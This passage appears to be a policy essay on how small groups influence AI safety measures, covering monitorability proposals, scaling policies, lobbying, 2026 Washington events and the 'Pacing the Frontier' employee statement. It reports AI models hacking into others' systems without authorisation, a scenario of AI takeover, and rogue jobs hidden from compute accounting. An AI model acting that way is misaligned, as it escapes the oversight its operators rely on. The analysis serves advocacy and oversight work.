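Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the 41, then urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Within days, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offered something close to such a standard. Redwood wants companies to report how much hidden reasoning their designs permit, have outsiders verify the reports, let third parties review the evidence on monitorability roughly every six months, and publish a policy on how they will trade off monitorability against performance. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six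 months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood concedes that its main measure is incomplete and that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property. It would probably have been much harder to find 22 lab employees to sign this proposal in 2025, but a company that ignored it could not claim to be following it.

European rules offer another way to check. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The Next Web notes that the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples are less informative when a model's reasoning no longer appears as text.

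If the promise in question is to measure and report, the paper did very well at the first stage and fairly well at the next two. Its effectiveness is more doubtful. On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to new designs, so even perfect compliance might not have prevented this.

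Delaney, Guest and Araujo followed up the subject for a small think tank in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. One of the three then became less sure of the idea, writing in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that readable reasoning was probably still worth preserving, but that the risk of backfiring seemed real and the project looked like "less of a clear win" than when they began. The post calls for technical research into how much efficiency labs would have to give up, which a group planning a campaign on this subject should probably find out first.

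### Scaling policies

A scaling policy ties a lab's safeguards to what its models can do. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain protections in place before a model has that capability. In the original version, a lab without the protections would pause until it had them.

ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, published the idea in September 2023. Anthropic had released the first such policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. Anthropic had therefore seen the idea before it was public, which shows how well private circulation can work. The acknowledgement is also better evidence of influence than most groups get.

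OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this type, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set themselves. By 2025 the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were similar in structure, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, although each lab had its own name for the thresholds.

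Legislators and regulators then built on what the companies were already doing. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, two years after a few people at a nonprofit proposed the idea of safety frameworks. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories to the EU's code of practice make a similar commitment.

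The labs would probably have written some kind of safety policy without ARC Evals, since the British government asked them to publish theirs before its November 2023 summit. But the policies seem to have got their form from ARC Evals, with safeguards that depend on tested capabilities instead of a list of good intentions.

OpenAI and Anthropic later weakened the strongest part of the idea. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

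This argument has some force, but it could equally have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to halt if the other leading labs also halted would have sounded weaker but might well have survived. The new laws didn't protect the pledge either. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. California required companies to have a policy and follow it, but let them decide its contents. People who want a measure to become law should pay close attention to which part of it the drafters copy.

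A lab can also pause training without having promised to. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls. It is unclear whether its scaling policy played any part in this.

### "AI 2027" and the proposal for delay

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario, not a position paper. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might come to do most AI research, and in one of its two endings they take over the world. It made no specific request, so there was nothing to adopt, and only the first of the four stages really applies.

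At that stage it did extremely well. Vice President JD Vance read it, and Axios wrote that it "created waves among AI researchers and the media". Very few publications by small groups reach anyone so powerful. But no decision can be traced to Vance's reading it. The White House obtained its commitments from the labs in September 2026, after a summer of unauthorised hacks by AI tools, and the hacks explain those commitments at least as well as an essay from the year before.

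There is weaker evidence that the scenario influenced researchers. In one of its sub-plots, AI systems stop reasoning in readable text. The commenter who said the monitorability paper committed nobody to anything also hoped the paper would prevent or delay that outcome. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, signed the paper and later pressed Pachocki for a standard. The scenario may have helped make the danger vivid, but it is hard to claim more than that, because the researchers who signed already knew the technical argument.

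The project's July 2026 proposal for delay to 2040 calls for the deal between the United States and China, which would stretch the last steps over perhaps a decade instead of a year. It also calls for AI companies to disclose "everything but the model weights". Its six authors know that a deadlocked Congress and tension with China make this unlikely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

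That is a reasonable position if a crisis might suddenly make governments look for a plan, since they would have little time to write one. But it means that a lack of adoption is almost no evidence of whether the proposal was worth writing. So far, neither government has agreed to a delay.

Other events may be effects of the proposal, but the evidence is weak. The Straits Times reports that at the end of July more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown, and that in September two members of Congress introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. Collecting 1,000 signatures takes time, so the organisers of the July call had probably started before the proposal came out. The link would be more convincing if either text had borrowed something distinctive from the proposal, such as the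 date 2040. Authors who want to trace their influence could deliberately include such a detail.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

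OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average score was a little over 50%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't say how would get zero. Security is also the subject on which a company has the best excuse for not disclosing what it does. Apple had also signed a year after the first group. The study is therefore imperfect evidence about implementation, and it doesn't show whether the measures worked. Its clearest finding is that the commitments were often worded too vaguely to establish what a company had to do, and that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the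 companies or inform the public.

The replies to the Brennan Center show that companies can answer questions about vaguely worded commitments without demonstrating that they kept them. The Center had asked about each numbered commitment, but Schrantz's reply for Amazon began with the company's eight "dimensions" of responsible AI and then described how customers can encrypt their data. Google did answer commitment by commitment. On protecting model weights, it explained that its models sit on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework". On sharing information about risks, it listed signing the Seoul commitments, a new set of promises, among the actions it had taken to meet the earlier commitment.

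The White House commitments of September 2026 are somewhat better, because they now have dates. By 1 January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired its auditor, though it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important.

The most common mistake among groups that campaign for such measures is probably to claim credit for something that was already under way. In September 2026, after several days of public alarm about AI safety, news emerged that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the talks had begun earlier, prompted by an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also found that the talks had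 started before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination on testing and audits. Anyone who had raised the alarm could still naturally have felt vindicated by the news.

Authors can guard against this by writing down, before they publish, what each lab already does and what it has announced. Friends inside the labs may be able to add what is planned. If a lab has done something a year later that isn't on the list, the paper may have influenced it.

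A lab can also adopt a measure in name only. It might publish its unmatched processor time every month but leave out the research clusters, where a rogue deployment would have the best chance of going unnoticed. The figure would be accurate and the auditor would confirm it, so outsiders would think the lab had kept its promise. Redwood closes a gap of this kind by insisting that internal prototypes be included. When outsiders can't see what a measure covers, they can still ask whether it has ever changed a decision, for instance by stopping a job or delaying a release. If a lab has run compute accounting for two years and can't name a single job that anyone had to explain, then unless its records were perfect from the start, nobody is checking them closely.

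## Briefing government

Officials seldom read position papers, so a three-person group with a paper on compute accounting will have to explain it in person. A briefing is a short meeting, often half an hour, in which they describe one problem to someone with a say over policy and ask for one thing. Briefings take little time or money, so even a group of three can give many of them. The main difficulty is finding the right person and meeting them when they can act on the request.

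### Whom to see, and when

In a legislature, the best person to brief is usually an aide. Aides write the first drafts of bills and advise members on how to vote, and the aides who matter most by far are those of the members negotiating the bill. In September 2026, three US senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from AI (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. A group with a view on that bill needed to reach the staff of those three.

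Government institutes that study AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are a better audience for technical proposals. They generally can't force a lab to do anything, but they can test an idea, and legislators ask them whether other people's ideas are sensible.

State governments are easier to reach and have often acted when Congress has not. In early September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials now have to list what a competent evaluator should know how to check, and the compute accounting group could ask them to add one item. This is probably a better opening for the group than anything in Congress, because officials have to write the list anyway.

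The best time to brief government is before a draft exists, when one aide can add a sentence. To add it later, negotiators would have to reopen an agreement. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing new models, so anyone who wanted to influence it had until about the end of July.

The other good time to brief officials is just after an incident, when those who had no time for the subject suddenly need somebody to explain it. A group can prepare by keeping a one-page briefing ready and adding two sentences about the incident on the day. But public alarm doesn't change the legislative calendar. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September, after a summer of incidents, the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

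### What to bring, and what to do afterwards

A briefing for an official needs only one page. It should say what could go wrong, what the official could do about it, what that would cost, and who will object and why. If the group leaves out the objections, the official will soon hear them from a company's lobbyist and wonder what else the group left out.

The request has to be something the official being briefed can do. An aide can put a sentence in a bill, for example, and an institute can run a trial, but nobody can act on a request as vague as "take AI risk seriously".

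A demonstration helps if it shows the problem itself. The compute accounting group could bring two printed lists of a week's jobs on a small cluster, one of which includes a job that nobody authorised, and ask the official to find that job. The official will probably fail, and the group can then show how compute accounting exposes the job. This takes five minutes and doesn't require anyone to believe in an AI takeover. The group should say that it planted the job, because an official who later discovers that a demonstration was staged will distrust the rest of the briefing.

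Following up is dull but important. The group should send the page again the same day, answer any question within a day or two, even if the answer is "we don't know", and offer to comment on draft text. It should also write down what the official asked and promised. Aides change jobs often, so a replacement may never have heard of the group, and the aide who left may now work for a more useful committee.

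Lab employees make more convincing witnesses than outsiders, but much of their useful knowledge is confidential. Their contracts normally forbid them to disclose model weights, training methods, customers' data, unfixed security flaws or anything about unreleased models. They also can't share financial news that would move a share price, and export controls may restrict what technical details they can discuss with foreign governments' officials. These restrictions still apply in a private meeting. Employees can still explain how such systems work in general, point to what their company has published, say whether a proposed rule would be practical, and suggest questions for the official to ask the company formally. They should make clear whether they are speaking for themselves. American law protects some reports of suspected lawbreaking, but a policy briefing doesn't count as one. An employee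 who wants to report suspected lawbreaking should see a lawyer first.

### How much a charity may spend on lobbying

American charities may lobby within limits. The default rule is that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is too vague to plan around. A charity can instead choose the expenditure test by filing Form 5768 with the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. It may then spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, with a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $1.5 million a year:

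limit = 0.20 × $500,000 + 0.15 × $500,000 + 0.10 × $500,000 = $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000

Up to a quarter of this, $56,250, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A group of three that spends $600,000 a year has a limit of $100,000 + $15,000 = $115,000. If it held 60 meetings about bills, each costing $800 in salaries and travel, it would spend $48,000. Briefings alone will rarely take a small charity over the limit, though an advertising campaign easily could.

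Under this test, lobbying means communicating a view on specific legislation to legislators, their staff or other officials who help to shape it, so many briefings don't count. Asking Klobuchar's aides to add a sentence to her bill is lobbying, but advising a state agency on how to write its certification rules is not, nor is giving technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. A charity that spends more than its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than half over four years. Groups that want to lobby more usually set up a sister organisation, often with "Action" in its name, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. Paid lobbyists may also have to register, under rules that differ between Washington and the states.

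### Evidence that briefings work

The best experimental evidence comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In the second, the researchers offered randomly chosen mayors a session about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Informing a mayor made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. Because the offers were random, this increase can't be explained by keen mayors being more likely both to attend sessions and to send letters.

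This is a large effect for one meeting, but it probably doesn't carry over very well to AI. Reminder letters cost almost nothing and bring in money, a mayor can order them without anyone else's consent, and nobody employs lobbyists to oppose them. The mayors also heard about trials that had measured how well the letters worked, whereas nobody can run a trial of how well compute accounting prevents an AI takeover. If the effect were the same for AI, briefing ten officials who could each adopt a measure would produce one extra adoption on average (10 × 0.10 = 1). With a tenth of the effect, a group would need to brief 100 such officials, which is twice the number of states.

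The experiment suggests that AI briefings are most promising when an official could act alone and easily but hasn't heard of the idea. This may be true of the people writing California's certification rules. Briefing a senator who already knows the arguments and disagrees with them is much less promising.

Campaigns on AI have counted the politicians they reached, but have had no control groups to measure their effect. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reported that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, including members of the House of Lords and of the devolved legislatures. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules. This is impressive for a small organisation and shows that legislators will meet strangers to discuss extinction, but it is weaker evidence of a change in policy. The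 British government had still not published the bill on powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, and the reader who looked up five of the MPs found only one speech.

Encode, a nonprofit with about three people working on policy, co-sponsored two AI safety bills in California, where outside organisations can sponsor a bill by helping to supply the idea or text and then campaigning for it. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Formal sponsorship is an unusually clear record of who worked on a law, but it doesn't show how much difference Encode made. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, other groups co-sponsored them, and an expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto helped shape SB 53. California might well have passed a similar law without Encode, and the group more likely influenced its timing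 and content.

### Washington from August to December 2026

Small groups had much less success in Washington. On 4 August, the White House invited Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to discuss the testing framework that the June order required. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the large labs had not seen the details beforehand.

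Details of the framework come mostly from leaks. It seems to cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said neither term had a clear definition. Companies would hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which their own staff would apparently have limited access to it. The limit on staff access is relevant to concerns about a lab takeover, since it affects how labs use unreleased models themselves. But outsiders can't suggest improvements to a text they haven't seen, and only a handful of companies were at the briefing.

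By September, the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had produced terms but no published text. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. Its signatories include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, Encode, the small research group FAR.AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027". They asked the government to set binding safety standards, make independent evaluations and audits mandatory, and ensure that federal law leaves states free to go further. The table compares these requests with the senators'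 draft and with the accord that six companies signed at the White House thirteen days later.

| Request in the letter | Senators' draft | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | A duty of care and a power to block releases | No; companies set their own standards |
| Mandatory independent audits | Senators still disputed who would run the tests | Outside auditors, but voluntary and hired by the companies |
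| States may go further | No; the draft would override state AI laws | State laws unaffected |

Neither the draft nor any other safety bill reached a vote before the election. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried and failed to speed up a bill requiring developers to install an emergency off-switch, according to Mark (2026), *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. It would have required labs to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

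Cruz objected, saying that the board would have too much power, that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). His own talks with Klobuchar had also stalled, and he told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

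The White House accord came out the same day. Under it, companies that train frontier models are to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Listed companies already supervise their accounts in a similar way. Mascellino (2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text allows that putting the steps into law may eventually make sense (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

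The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October. The task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The auditors, the internal team and a plan for technical controls are due by 31 December, and minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is less firm. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A small group with one request to make of the task force could reasonably ask it to set that deadline.

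### Who moved Washington

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the US government. The accord commits companies to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and three of the six signatories had disclosed that their models had done something of the kind. Without these incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, the accord would probably not include that commitment. The coming election added pressure. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

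The companies shaped the response. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Company leaders also have influence that no charity can match. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That is 111 times what a charity with a budget of $1.5 million a year may legally spend on lobbying, and charities may not give to such committees at all. Brockman was at the White House when the companies signed the accord, and the organisers of the letter were not, though the donation doesn't prove that money bought the accord.

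The timing suggests that the accord's external auditors did not result from the letter, although they resemble its second request. On 12 September, four days before the letter, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. The signatories mentioned recent voluntary commitments and complained that these were not enough. The letter's distinctive demand was for mandatory audits, but the accord does not make them mandatory.

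The letter also can't be credited with the survival of state laws, because Congress passed nothing that could have overridden them. It may have made some senators more resistant to a bad bargain, and meeting notes or draft text might one day show this. Small groups have a stronger claim to have laid the groundwork in California, where Encode's sponsorship is on record. In Washington, Americans for Responsible Innovation at least made the secrecy of the testing framework harder to defend, with a line that reporters could quote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The White House still kept the framework private.

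### Alarmism and incumbents

Critics say that such advocacy frightens officials into bad policy. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in the same month he signed the accord. Cruz's complaint about haste is more reasonable. Officials who have just heard that everyone might die are poorly placed to weigh a bill's details, and they may pass one that does little to prevent an AI takeover and causes a lot of harm elsewhere.

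The incidents partly answer the charge of alarmism. Models got into other organisations' computers without authorisation, and officials can want to stop that whether or not they believe AI could cause extinction. But a containment failure is much less serious than a takeover, and an honest briefer makes that distinction clear. If an official asks about extinction, the briefer gives the range of expert estimates rather than a confident prediction, partly because an official is unlikely to invite back someone whose confident prediction turned out to be wrong.

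The other charge is that safety rules serve the largest companies. Compliance has fixed costs that Google can bear more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026), as one would expect if they thought it would not harm them. Smaller labs told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

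This is a good argument against the framework but a poor one against the letter, whose signatories asked for the government, not the companies, to set the standards and wanted evaluations to be transparent. Large companies have also opposed some of the rules said to protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all criticised SB 1047, which Encode had backed. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI had a subpoena served on Encode's general counsel, who publicly accused the company of intimidation.

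Even so, a group can help incumbents by accident. A rule that every developer must account for all its compute would inconvenience Google but could ruin a company of ten people. Limiting the rule to developers that train with very large amounts of compute would solve most of the problem. For now, those are also the only developers where a lab takeover is at all likely.

A harder problem for small groups is that they don't control what Congress agrees to. Cruz wants any federal standards to deal with state laws, so a group that persuades Congress to act might end up with a weak national rule in place of the stronger one it helped pass in California. This is why state powers were one of the three requests in the September letter. A group that can't follow the negotiations closely enough to notice such a trade may do better to take its one-page brief to officials in Sacramento.

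## Persuading colleagues and organising joint statements

Lab employees can also argue for a measure inside their own lab. Their colleagues decide what the lab logs, who reads the logs and which jobs run on its computers, and an employee can usually raise the subject with them without asking permission. If enough colleagues agree, they can make a joint statement with staff at rival labs, which is harder to organise but attracts far more attention.

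### Small acts inside a lab

A twenty-minute talk at a team meeting is a good start for an engineer who wants their lab to adopt compute accounting. It takes an afternoon to prepare, and the questions afterwards show which objections matter. The engineer can then answer those objections in a one-page memo, and should show it first to whoever runs the computing cluster. That person would have to do the work and could easily block a proposal that came as a surprise.

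Asking leadership a specific question can achieve more than giving a speech. For example, an employee could ask what percentage of last month's processor time the company can match to authorised jobs. The answer is a number, and if no executive knows it, everyone at the meeting will see that. Sending the question in advance is kinder and usually gets a better answer. A reading group works more slowly. Six people who meet for an hour a week won't change a policy, but they will find out who else is worried and can ask each other to co-sign a memo.

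Colleagues are more likely to listen to someone whose ordinary work they respect, especially if they can check the claim on a system they run themselves. They quickly lose patience with someone who brings up the same danger in meetings about other things, or who treats them as reckless for doing their jobs. Talking to journalists without permission probably does the most damage, because executives may then trust all safety staff less, including those who weren't involved. But employees can be too cautious. Someone who feels vaguely afraid of posting a blunt message in an internal channel should try to work out exactly what would happen if they did, because there may well be no consequences.

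*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of an internal campaign. Turner wanted Google to refuse military deals that would allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This aim differs from preventing an AI takeover, but the same methods can be used for both. In February 2026, he posted a message in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff, which received more than 125 heart reactions, and he privately contacted the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner had first reached Dean simply by messaging him.

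He had much less success with senior management. At Dean's suggestion he emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and none of them replied. Later he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Demis Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but they did not act on it before Google signed a deal. The proposal may have been too long, but the lack of a deadline for responding was probably a bigger problem.

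### Organising a statement across companies

People at rival labs can't easily tell how many of the others share their worries, so each may keep quiet, believing that hardly anyone else would speak. A joint statement helps because its readers learn where the signatories stand and know that other readers have learned it too. Staff at Google and OpenAI made this point in a February 2026 letter about pressure from the Pentagon, whose strategy, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

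Organisers first need to find wording that many people can sign, and every extra request reduces the number of signatures. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people would sign a statement with one request, and each further request puts off 30% of those who remain. Three further requests would leave 2,000 × 0.7³ = 686 people. Organisers should therefore choose the request they most want and test the draft on the most sceptical person whose name they hope to get.

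Somebody has to check that the signatories work where they say they do. A message from a work email address is the easiest proof, but the employer can read it. A colleague who has already been checked can instead vouch for a newcomer, or the newcomer can show a staff badge on a video call. Checking is tedious but important, because a reporter who finds one invented name will doubt all the others. Anonymous signatories need the same check, so at least one person has to know who they are. That person should work outside the labs and delete each signatory's proof of employment as soon as they have checked it.

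Senior people are worth recruiting early because their names reassure junior staff and appear first in news reports. Fame within the field can matter as much as rank. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the largest such statement so far, under his real name, but the organisers decided his pseudonym was "cooler".

As with briefings, the best time to release a joint statement is usually soon after an incident, so organisers should have the text and most of the signatures ready beforehand. They should also prepare for a leak. Before other outlets had the story, Bloomberg reported that "Pacing the Frontier" was circulating (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

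### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two small nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode AI had also co-sponsored California's safety bills.

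The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

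In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures a few days later. About 86% of those (1,134) were already there at launch, so most of the recruiting happened before the public saw the text.

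Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company had signed by the evening of the launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures:

| Company | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and the last row is the least reliable. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so that number seems to cover only DeepMind, but some signatories work elsewhere in Google. The true share is therefore lower, both for DeepMind alone and for Google as a whole. Mowshowitz points out that the share was much larger among the best-known researchers than among staff overall. He also found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent.

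The 90% or more of staff who didn't sign may not all have disagreed, since some will never have seen the statement and others don't sign things. But the signatures don't show that lab employees in general want a way to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In early June, more than seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The statement therefore made less difference than the list of names suggests. Its effect was that people at several rival companies publicly accepted what had been one company's position.

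### Why the signatories asked for the means and not for a slowdown

No company can yet verify that its rivals have slowed down too, so nobody would have known how to enforce an immediate slowdown if the signatories had called for one. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of the signatories he talked to "don't want a pause", but do want the option of one with support from a third party.

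The narrower request also let people sign who disagree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban.

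The organisers published comments like these beside the common text, and seventy signatories had left one by the first day. This is a good idea for any joint statement, because the common text can stay mild enough to attract sceptics while the more worried signatories say what they think under their own names.

Some readers missed the distinction anyway. A CNN story, which ABC11 republished as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Organisers could make such misreadings less likely by giving reporters a one-sentence summary that states what the signatories did not ask for.

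### Whether the wording was too soft

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause. Its first sentence describes a dramatically better future as possible but "not guaranteed". Soares finds this a strange description of a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He writes that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close the bridge immediately.

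He also objects to the phrase "address emerging risks", because a reader might think it refers to the recent break-ins while a signatory thinks it refers to human extinction. He does not believe that security measures or stronger oversight could contain machines that improve themselves beyond human ability. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed, and praised its sentence about capabilities advancing faster than control.

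Mowshowitz agrees with much of this and was sad that the first sentence wasn't stronger, but he defends the statement because he thinks the organisers could not have said more without losing signatories. He thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and that many people would not have signed if the statement had said "stop". He considers "pace" a better choice because it had none of the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". He accepts that security measures wouldn't be enough, but he thinks they would still be necessary, and that people who agree on a necessary step can argue later about whether it is enough.

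In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that named extinction and ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, so blunt language about the danger does not necessarily drive away the heads of labs. But the statement made no request of anyone in particular, while "Pacing the Frontier" made a request of a named government but was softer about the danger. It may be hard to combine a blunt diagnosis with a specific request, though nobody seems to have tested this. Organisers of the next statement could easily test it by showing each of two versions to 50 likely signatories.

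The more serious problem with soft wording is that officials may conclude the danger is modest. Lab staff can correct that impression in briefings and personal comments. If signatories who privately expect a serious chance of extinction never say so, readers can only guess at their view.

### What followed by December

One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on the employees' own management, and doubted that this one would change US policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and can point to a credible public signal to justify acting.

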